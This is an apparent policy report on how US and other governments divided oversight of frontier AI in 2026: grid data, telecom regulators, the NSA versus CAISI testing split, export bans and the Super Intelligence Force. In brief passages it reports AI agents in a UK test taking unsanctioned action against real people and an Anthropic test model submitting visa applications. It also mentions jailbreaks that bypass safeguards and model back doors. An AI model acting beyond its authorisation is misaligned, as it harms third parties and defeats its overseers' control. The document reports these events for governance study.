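Researchers can assemble these scattered records without any legal power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of the largest AI data centres, which it compiles from permits, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling equipment is especially useful because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The researchers can use the number and size of the cooling units on a roof to estimate how much heat the building is designed to remove, and therefore how much power the chips can draw.

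A site's power supply can be used to estimate its computing capacity. Suppose a 50 MW site only trains models, and each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site could then power about 33,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure as the threshold above which developers had to report a model to the government. On these assumptions, NERC's registration threshold would cover a site able to train such a model in about three months.

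The estimate depends on which chips are inside, how well the software uses them and how much of the site is occupied. Satellite images show none of these, and assumptions about each can be wrong by a wide margin. Connection requests can overstate how much will be built, since companies may ask several utilities for power for a project that they will build only once.

### What the electricity meter leaves out

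The calculation above is an upper bound on what a site could train. The same 50 MW could run a chatbot, mine cryptocurrency or train a weather model. A regulator might be able to distinguish these from a report of "expected uses" if the owner fills it in honestly and updates it when plans change. The regulator would still not know whether the resulting model can find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen. Those abilities depend on the training data, the methods and later adjustments, and testers discover them by examining the model.

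Better training methods further weaken the link between electricity use and a model's ability. If researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability, one site can train a model that would once have needed two, without using more electricity. Regulators can also learn little from power data about a model after training. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the power used to train it, so a thief who copied the model could run it on equipment that no grid operator would notice.

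The draft standards would register whoever owns or operates a site, but many AI developers rent space or computing time from others, so the register may contain no information about them. A developer could also split a training run across buildings in several places, each below 50 MW, though this makes the engineering harder.

Power data are therefore best suited to helping testers decide where to look. They could show that a developer unknown to the testers is building a very large site, or contradict a company's claim that it has no major project under way. The data can help in this way only if they reach someone who tests models.

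### Does anyone pass the data on?

FERC's July order does not require anyone to share data with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which it never mentions. It directs NERC to file standards, definitions and a work plan with FERC. The draft standards do make grid operators pass operational data to entities that need them, but Meier's outline ties those data to planning, monitoring and assessing the grid, so a body that tests AI models would struggle to qualify. The European regulation on data centres also creates no duty to give site figures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, even though the Commission itself runs the database.

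Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also told companies with very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power to the Commerce Department. Such reports would be more useful to a tester than grid data, because they come from the company that controls the computers and give computing power directly.

This looks like a gap caused by fragmentation, since one agency is about to collect information that another could use, and no rule provides for sharing it. It would be hard to show that the gap has caused a failure, because the Commerce Department's testers can read about the largest sites in the press or in Epoch AI's database, and the leading US developers already deal with the government. The lack of such a rule would matter more for a developer that kept its project quiet or refused to cooperate. If a developer refused, the testers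 would know where the computers were but still have no legal means of examining the model.

Under the draft standards, by contrast, a data centre would have to obey grid operators' instructions, which could include an order to cut its demand. But Congress gave FERC and NERC these powers to keep the grid reliable. An operator would be acting outside that purpose if it disconnected a site that was causing no grid problems just because a tester had warned about a model, and the site's owner would have a strong case in court.

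### Why telecom regulators received AI duties

A telecom authority learns even less about frontier AI from its normal work. It may hear of outages, new cables or unusual traffic, but none of these identifies a model. Several governments have still turned to their telecom regulators for AI oversight, mostly because the regulators already have engineers, lawyers and some independence from ministers.

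Germany's Bundesnetzagentur regulates electricity, gas, telecoms, post and railways. When the EU AI Act required each member state to name supervisory authorities, the German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur for the central role in its draft implementing law. The agency already checked whether radio equipment on sale met technical rules, a task that resembles the product supervision in the AI Act, and choosing it avoided the delay of setting up a new agency. Finland gave a similar coordinating role to Traficom, its transport and communications agency, and the Czech government selected its telecom office.

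Germany has made one agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, responsible for energy, telecoms and AI, but the agency has received neither the relevant data nor the relevant legal power for frontier models. The AI Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission's AI Office, so the Bundesnetzagentur mainly deals with AI products and their uses. German data centres also report their energy figures to a register at a different federal office. Merging mandates helps only if the merged body receives both the data and the legal power.

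India's telecom regulator, by contrast, did not consider itself the right body to regulate AI. The government had asked the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India for advice on using AI in telecoms. In July 2023 the regulator argued that rules for a single sector would not be enough, and proposed an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to cover all sectors. Agencies rarely recommend that somebody else take charge of a growing field, and Wilson's account of agencies that prefer autonomy to expansion fits this case better than the popular image of empire-building. The government did not adopt the proposal, and its AI guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing regulators with a coordinating group above them.

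### The FCC and state AI laws

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has narrow authority over AI. In February 2024 it ruled that a 1991 law against unwanted automated calls also covers calls with AI-generated voices. The ruling was uncontroversial because the law already restricted calls using an "artificial" voice.

In December 2025, a Trump administration executive order told the FCC's chairman to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. State laws matter because Congress has passed no general safety law for frontier AI. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

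An executive order cannot expand the FCC's statutory authority. The Communications Act of 1934 gives the commission authority over communication by wire and radio. Companies deliver AI models over these networks, but banks and newspapers also use them to deliver services, and the FCC is not considered their regulator. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a case about internet access, a federal appeals court held that the FCC cannot override state law where it has no authority to regulate. Supporters of the plan would have to persuade a court that an AI model is a communications service, or that state AI laws obstruct one.

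If the FCC somehow displaced state laws without gaining the staff and power to examine models itself, it would replace overlapping oversight with a gap in oversight. A state office would lose its incident reports, and the federal body responsible for the replacement would know little about frontier AI. A disclosure standard with strict duties could avoid this if the reports went to people able to assess them.

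### Ofcom and chatbots

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has much stronger powers, though over a different problem. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom can demand information, fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block the service.

Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the service works. The Act applies to services where users can encounter content from other users, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained in an open letter of November 2024 that these include sites where users share chatbots they have made and AI tools that search several websites. A chatbot that talks privately to one user and does not search the web may not be covered. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into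 the social network X over sexualised images that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok. It could do so because people were sharing the images on X, which the Act clearly covers.

The British government said in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. That would remove an odd distinction between chatbots, but the duties would still cover only what a service shows its users. The Online Safety Act 2023 doesn't let Ofcom demand a test of a model's hacking ability before release, or inspect a model that a developer uses only internally. Britain's AI Security Institute has staff who can run such tests, but it cannot impose fines as Ofcom can. Giving Ofcom the institute's results would help with harmful content, but Ofcom would need a wider law before it could act on the dangers from hacking ability or internal use.

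### The gaps, by what is missing

Only a missing handover is clearly a product of fragmentation, since merging the agencies would not by itself supply the missing powers or data.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Grid, permit and efficiency records do not show which model a site trains or how dangerous it is | Data |
| The proposed US register omits sites below 50 MW and may not identify a developer that rents its computers | Data |
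| No rule in FERC's order or the draft standards sends data on large sites to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Handover |
| The EU data-centre regulation does not require anyone to give site figures to the AI Office | Handover |
| Grid operators and air regulators can restrict a site over reliability or pollution, but not over a dangerous model | Power |
| The FCC has no clear authority over AI models, although the White House asked it to consider a national standard | Power |
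| Ofcom cannot require tests for dangerous capabilities, and the 2023 Act leaves out some private chatbots | Power |

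## How is the testing of frontier models split between security services and science ministries?

The people who test AI models work either for science ministries, which employ AI researchers and have access agreements with developers, or for security services, which know how foreign states break into computer networks. Judging whether a model is dangerous often requires both kinds of agency.

To test a model's hacking ability, testers give it a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it, and count how often it succeeds. Giving the model suitable tools and enough time is AI research, and doing it badly makes a dangerous model look harmless. But a high score does not show how much the ability matters. A model that rediscovers flaws from public lists is less worrying than one that can get into a defended military network, and building a realistic test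 of the second ability takes classified knowledge of such networks.

Civilian testers can also work publicly, so outsiders may spot their mistakes. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a product of Scale's work with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI.

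The NSA has its own centre, which General Paul Nakasone announced when he was the agency's director, to bring together its work on AI security (Defense Daily, *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*). *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, cites reporting that the two centres work together on evaluations. But Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies in July. Both accounts could be right, since staff can cooperate on a test while their superiors disagree about who is in charge.

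### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gives tasks to many bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and defends civilian government networks; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the Commerce Department's measurement agency and CAISI's parent; and the national cyber director, who works in the White House.

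| Clause | Task | Who leads | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), 2(b) | Defend classified and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Defense Department | – |
| 2(c) | Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies; help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive tools | CISA | Budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
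| 2(e), 2(f) | Look for grant money; hire more security specialists | Budget office; personnel office | National cyber director and CISA, on grants |
| 3(a) | Build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, Commerce through NIST |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same three |
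| 4 | Prosecute people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney general | – |

Clause 3(a), the centre of the testing system, is awkwardly drafted. It requires the three lead agencies to determine the threshold at which a model becomes "covered", but then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. On a literal reading, the director sets the threshold, and clause 3(b) leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators assume that the director makes both decisions. The difference may be small in practice, since a precise threshold largely determines which models meet it.

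Before deciding, the director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. This shorter list omits Commerce, CAISI's parent, which therefore has a say in building the benchmark but no guaranteed say in the determination. It also omits the Treasury, although the Treasury jointly leads the work.

Under clause 3(b), developers may ask whether a model they are developing is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early. Access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Clause 3(c) says the section does not authorise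 mandatory licensing, so the main consequence of being "covered" is a request for access that the developer can refuse.

The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to keep government and company teams from duplicating each other's searches for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before 2026, but it has long been responsible for the security of the banking sector, and Horizon describes its secretary, Scott Bessent, as one of the most active voices on AI that year. Placing the clearinghouse there partly separates the testing of models for hacking ability from the repair of the flaws they find. The NSA has a consulting role in the clearinghouse, but the order does not require the agency to pass on flaws found during a test.

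The order does not mention any energy or telecom regulator, and it mentions local utilities only as recipients of security tools. The lead agencies may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they could invite FERC or the FCC but do not have to. The Congressional Research Service notes that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a companion directive Trump signed on 5 June, gives the Department of Energy a part in securing data centres. The memorandum does not mention Commerce, so it gives CAISI no way to get the grid data either.

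### Who decides if the agencies disagree?

The NSA's director decides on the threshold after consulting. For the rest of Section 3, the order provides no way to settle disputes and does not make clear which of the three leading agencies comes first. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks names the lead agency first in each entry, but it includes the voluntary framework twice, once with the NSA first and once with the Treasury first.

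No one has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to release, either. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, considers what would happen if 30 days ran out before the tests were finished, or while the testers and developer were still arguing over a fix. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead, though it would know that the government has other ways to hurt it.

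Section 5 preserves each agency's existing legal authority, so an agency that loses a dispute with other agencies over a model can still act alone under its own statute. Commerce acted alone ten days after the signing, when it used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

The framework the White House drew up over the summer does not seem to have put anyone in charge of settling disputes between agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House in August, reported that various officials would carry out the review instead of a single office. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), in September, found that companies still did not know who would review their models. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on AI, as the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*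 (2026) reported. Clayton is now the obvious person to settle a dispute between the NSA and Commerce, but he also heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

Theory suggested having many testers, one place to collect their findings and one agency required to respond. The order provides for several testers and for someone to apply a label, but it doesn't require anyone to act on the test results.

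### Two civilian institutes

CAISI dates from the Biden administration, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under a new name in June 2025. Its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it these main duties:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
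- assess foreign AI systems, including the possibility of hidden back doors;
- develop tests together with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The last duty can conflict with the first, because evidence that an American model is dangerous could strengthen the case for the foreign rules that the centre is supposed to resist.

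None of these duties has a basis in statute. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, points out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to the centre. Its standing depends on support from the commerce secretary and the White House, which was unsteady in 2026. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days in April and the replacement resigned after a few months. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce.

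The centre is small but had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, the Miami Herald reported. Congress provides $10 million a year, but Transformer puts the centre's annual funding at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million federal technology loan that covers two years.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has almost six times that budget and more than three times the staff. ABC News's ratio of eight to one is based on the $10 million figure, so both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. AISI also relies on voluntary access. It describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind and work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under memoranda between those companies and the British government.

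AISI's advantage over CAISI comes partly from its connections. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025, and AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. A civilian institute can evidently gain some of a security service's knowledge by hiring people who worked there.

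Transformer also compared system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is decent evidence that AISI's testers find important flaws, but much weaker evidence that Britain divides the work better. Developers choose what to credit, CAISI may have reported flaws that nobody published, and the sixfold difference in budget could alone explain the result.

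### The case for the NSA

The dispute over who should test frontier models began before the order. In May 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), which suggests that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials had also discussed giving the Pentagon the lead in testing AI that federal, state and local governments deploy.

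One argument for having the NSA test frontier models is that its analysts specialise in foreign hacking and can test a model against flaws and defences that civilians are not allowed to see. Another is that it has capacity the other lead agencies lack. CISA has lost about a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed director in Trump's second term. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CISA did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the NSA and CAISI did. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead a government-wide response.

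Secrecy can also make a test better. If the tasks become public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the score will then be a poor measure of its ability. Criminals can also use published results to identify which model is worth stealing. These are sound reasons to keep the test questions and some results private, but not the method, the threshold or the name of whoever made the decision.

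### The case for civilian testers

OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. Their view deserves somewhat less weight because developers have an obvious reason to prefer a tester with little money and no legal power. Other arguments for a civilian agency are stronger.

The NSA has its own interest in the models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants "access to all the models" and intends to use it. The article also cites reporting by *The New York Times* that the agency was trying out a version of Mythos, partly to see if it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking ability has a reason to keep quiet about that ability and to keep the model available. Nobody has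 shown that this has distorted an evaluation, and regular use also teaches the NSA's staff what the models can do, which helps them test. But the conflict of interest is real, and outsiders would have trouble detecting its effects.

Another difficulty is that the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold. CAISI's duties cover biology and chemistry as well as cyber capabilities. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories also have classified facilities and deep knowledge of these fields, and in 2025 the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested the department as a possible home for such tests. The NSA's expertise is a strong reason to put it in charge of the most sensitive hacking tests, but little reason to put it in charge of tests for other dangers.

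Moving the work to civilians would not guarantee independence. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's informal reporting to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, while others said that closeness to the president might bring it influence and money. Both effects are plausible, and both follow from the lack of a statute. Any new civilian tester without one would be just as exposed.

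In a letter of 26 June to the two White House officials responsible, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The order gives that task to the lead agencies together, and developers could probably misread it in the same way.

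### What classification does to outside checks

A developer cannot easily contest a label that comes from a secret test. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Breaking Defense that a company "can decline the program" but not the label. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer whose model is wrongly labelled would need some other law to sue under, and would first have to find out why it got the label. Failing to label a dangerous model could be worse. If the benchmark misses an important kind of attack, outside researchers will not notice, because they cannot see what it measures.

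The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies still make the final decision. Staff at these centres already handle classified work and do not depend on developers for money. The proposal would catch some technical errors at modest cost. But the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the centres already work for the agencies they would be checking, so their independence from the NSA is less credible than their independence from developers.

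The White House has also kept more secret than the order requires. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the voluntary framework need not be. The White House withheld it anyway, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies at the August briefing could not take pictures of the document, so some were working from memory. Because the White House chose this secrecy, a single testing agency under it could have been just as secretive.

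CAISI has continued to publish since June, when the administration reportedly stopped it from doing so. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes later work on three Chinese models and draft guidance on testing, but no assessment of a new American model. In 2024, the centre and AISI published joint tests of American models. They still publish together, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI has also reported that during one of its own routine cyber tests, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. Other testers can learn from such a report, but not from a similar mishap in a classified programme.

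The public can thus read the American government's findings on Chinese models more easily than its findings on American ones. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and the White House framework does not cover open models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. If the lag stays that short, an ability that the NSA examines in a closed American model could appear in an open-weight model about four months later, with no review before release.

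## How did US agencies handle powerful models in 2026, and was fragmentation to blame?

In 2026, American officials made their main decisions about frontier AI under laws that Congress had written for other purposes, or with no legal authority at all. They shut off Anthropic's best models for several weeks, persuaded OpenAI to hold back a release, and declared Anthropic a security risk while continuing to work with it. The White House backed most of these decisions, which weakens the case for blaming fragmentation, even though several agencies took part.

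### April to June: the White House sidelines CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had access to powerful models through agreements, and it had staff who could test them. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its head in April, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

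On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. A few days later the notice disappeared from its website. Gold's late-August CNN investigation, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, cites people familiar with the matter who said the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

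Trump signed the order on 2 June. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, which GAO would call duplication. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" with many agencies contributing.

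Most of this comes from unnamed officials, though anyone could see that the notice was gone. The ban on meetings is the most relevant to fragmentation, because it closed a channel between agencies. Other channels stayed open. The centre kept testing models, and Gold reports that the NSA was still working with it in August.

### The export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. In the second week of June, it released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for ordinary customers. On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the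 models from Americans too.

According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' safeguards. An export rule fits that problem poorly because it depends on who receives a technology, and an American criminal could have bypassed the safeguards the same way.

By mid-July the government had still not published its reasons for imposing or lifting the ban. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that anonymous officials cited a weakness found by Amazon, but that the same weakness existed in less capable models on the market since October 2025. Anthropic called the government's actions overblown and without basis in technical facts. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but an agency with good evidence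 could have answered it, at least in outline.

The decision legally belonged to Commerce. Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence. CAISI's new head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. *Politico* named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. All seven came from the White House, the Treasury or the leadership of Commerce, and none came from CAISI, CISA or the NSA.

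Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The formal testing process played no part in these events because it did not exist yet. The June order had given the agencies 60 days to build it (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), and the bureau acted on the tenth day.

Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that the approach was unsustainable. The government allowed the wider release a few days after lifting the restrictions on Anthropic, again without an official explanation. CAISI also played only a marginal role in this decision.

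### Two policies towards one company

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began before these events and outlasted most of them. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

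The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling was still in force in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

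Meanwhile the White House worked closely with the company, and Trump told Axios in the summer that he no longer saw it as a national security threat. The NSA was using Mythos, even though the agency is part of the department that had declared the model's developer a risk.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. The administration responded to the growing alarm with a White House accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

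On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI developers, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves. Citing a White House account, Stan (2026) adds in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

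Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is not on the task force. This is odd, because the June order made CISA one of three lead agencies for frontier models, and its main job is protecting critical infrastructure.

Michael is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks", which are ways round a model's safeguards. A single reporting system would meet a need that the theory identified, if CISA and CAISSI can read the reports too. But it would belong to an official of the department that Anthropic was fighting in court, so the company may hesitate to volunteer embarrassing details. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned all developers that they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not announce a penalty,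 and no general federal law on frontier AI requires developers to notify them.

The force held a further meeting with the six companies in early December and agreed on dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
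| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Illinois had gone further in July by passing a law that requires third-party audits of AI models. The federal plan may still produce useful information, but only if somebody in government can read an audit critically. As of November, the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their pledges.

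The position of CAISSI's staff within the government is unsettled. Formally, they report to the head of NIST, who is also the centre's acting director, and through NIST to the commerce secretary. ABC News described a request that they also report informally to a White House office. That might fix one weakness of the June decisions, when decision-makers paid little attention to the centre's tests, but informal reporting leaves less of a record. The Commerce Department has meanwhile kept a larger role than the June order gave it. Curi found in October that it was managing the voluntary model reviews and had already completed them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

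### The cryptographic findings of December

By contrast, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported flaws in encryption to the government, agencies shared the warning with each other fairly well, but problems arose when they explained it to the public.

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance.

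Neither document named the affected algorithms or the companies. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on weaknesses in the mathematics behind the *new* post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agencies were referring to that research. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's push as following from that research. A reader who made this connection might have wrongly distrusted the algorithms that the government wanted everyone to adopt.

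NIST writes the civilian encryption standards, so it was well placed to clear this up. Late on 3 December it posted a short statement expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the old ones. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, notes in the post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithm and did not seem to address the unpublished findings. Outside experts instead shared inferences and tips from sources, several of which pointed to elliptic curves, a method that protects much of the web. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

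Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did somewhat better. On 2 December its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster but advised most users to take a "measured approach". After a US briefing, the centre also confirmed that the unpublished discovery was valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was separate from Anthropic's published work, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The centre did not name the algorithms, so the American agencies could have given the same clarification without revealing how to break them.

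Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on encryption because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which both recommends codes and breaks them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. NIST would be more credible, but secrecy rules would still limit what it could tell the public.

A further dispute concerns who may do such research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. On 8 December it disputed reports of a pause and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett,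 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to control this kind of work. Soghoian replied that foreign developers would continue it anyway. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically controlled the spread of American cryptography, so a rule run by the NSA could create a new overlap between the two agencies' roles.

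### Applying the three tests

The three tests for blaming the split give these answers for the events of 2026:

| Event | Warning or power in government? | Lost because of the split? | Would one body have done better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of CAISI's head | Yes, CAISI had access and testers | No, the White House intervened | Unlikely, since the White House could also have removed its head |
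| Deleted notice and ban on meetings | Yes, CAISI's agreements and test results | Partly, but on White House instructions | Somewhat, because colleagues need no interagency meeting |
| Halt to public reports | Yes, CAISI's assessments | No | Unlikely |
| Export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, CAISI's tests and the export bureau's power | Doubtful, since both offices belong to Commerce | Perhaps |
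| Delay of GPT-5.6 | Little sign of legal power | No | No, it would also have had to ask |
| Pentagon designation | Yes, the Pentagon's power over suppliers | No warning went missing, but policies conflicted | Perhaps more consistent |
| July hacking incidents | No known warning, and no power to inspect | No | No |
| Cryptographic findings | Yes, at the NSA and CISA at least | Not the warning, but possibly the explanation | Possibly, judging by Britain |

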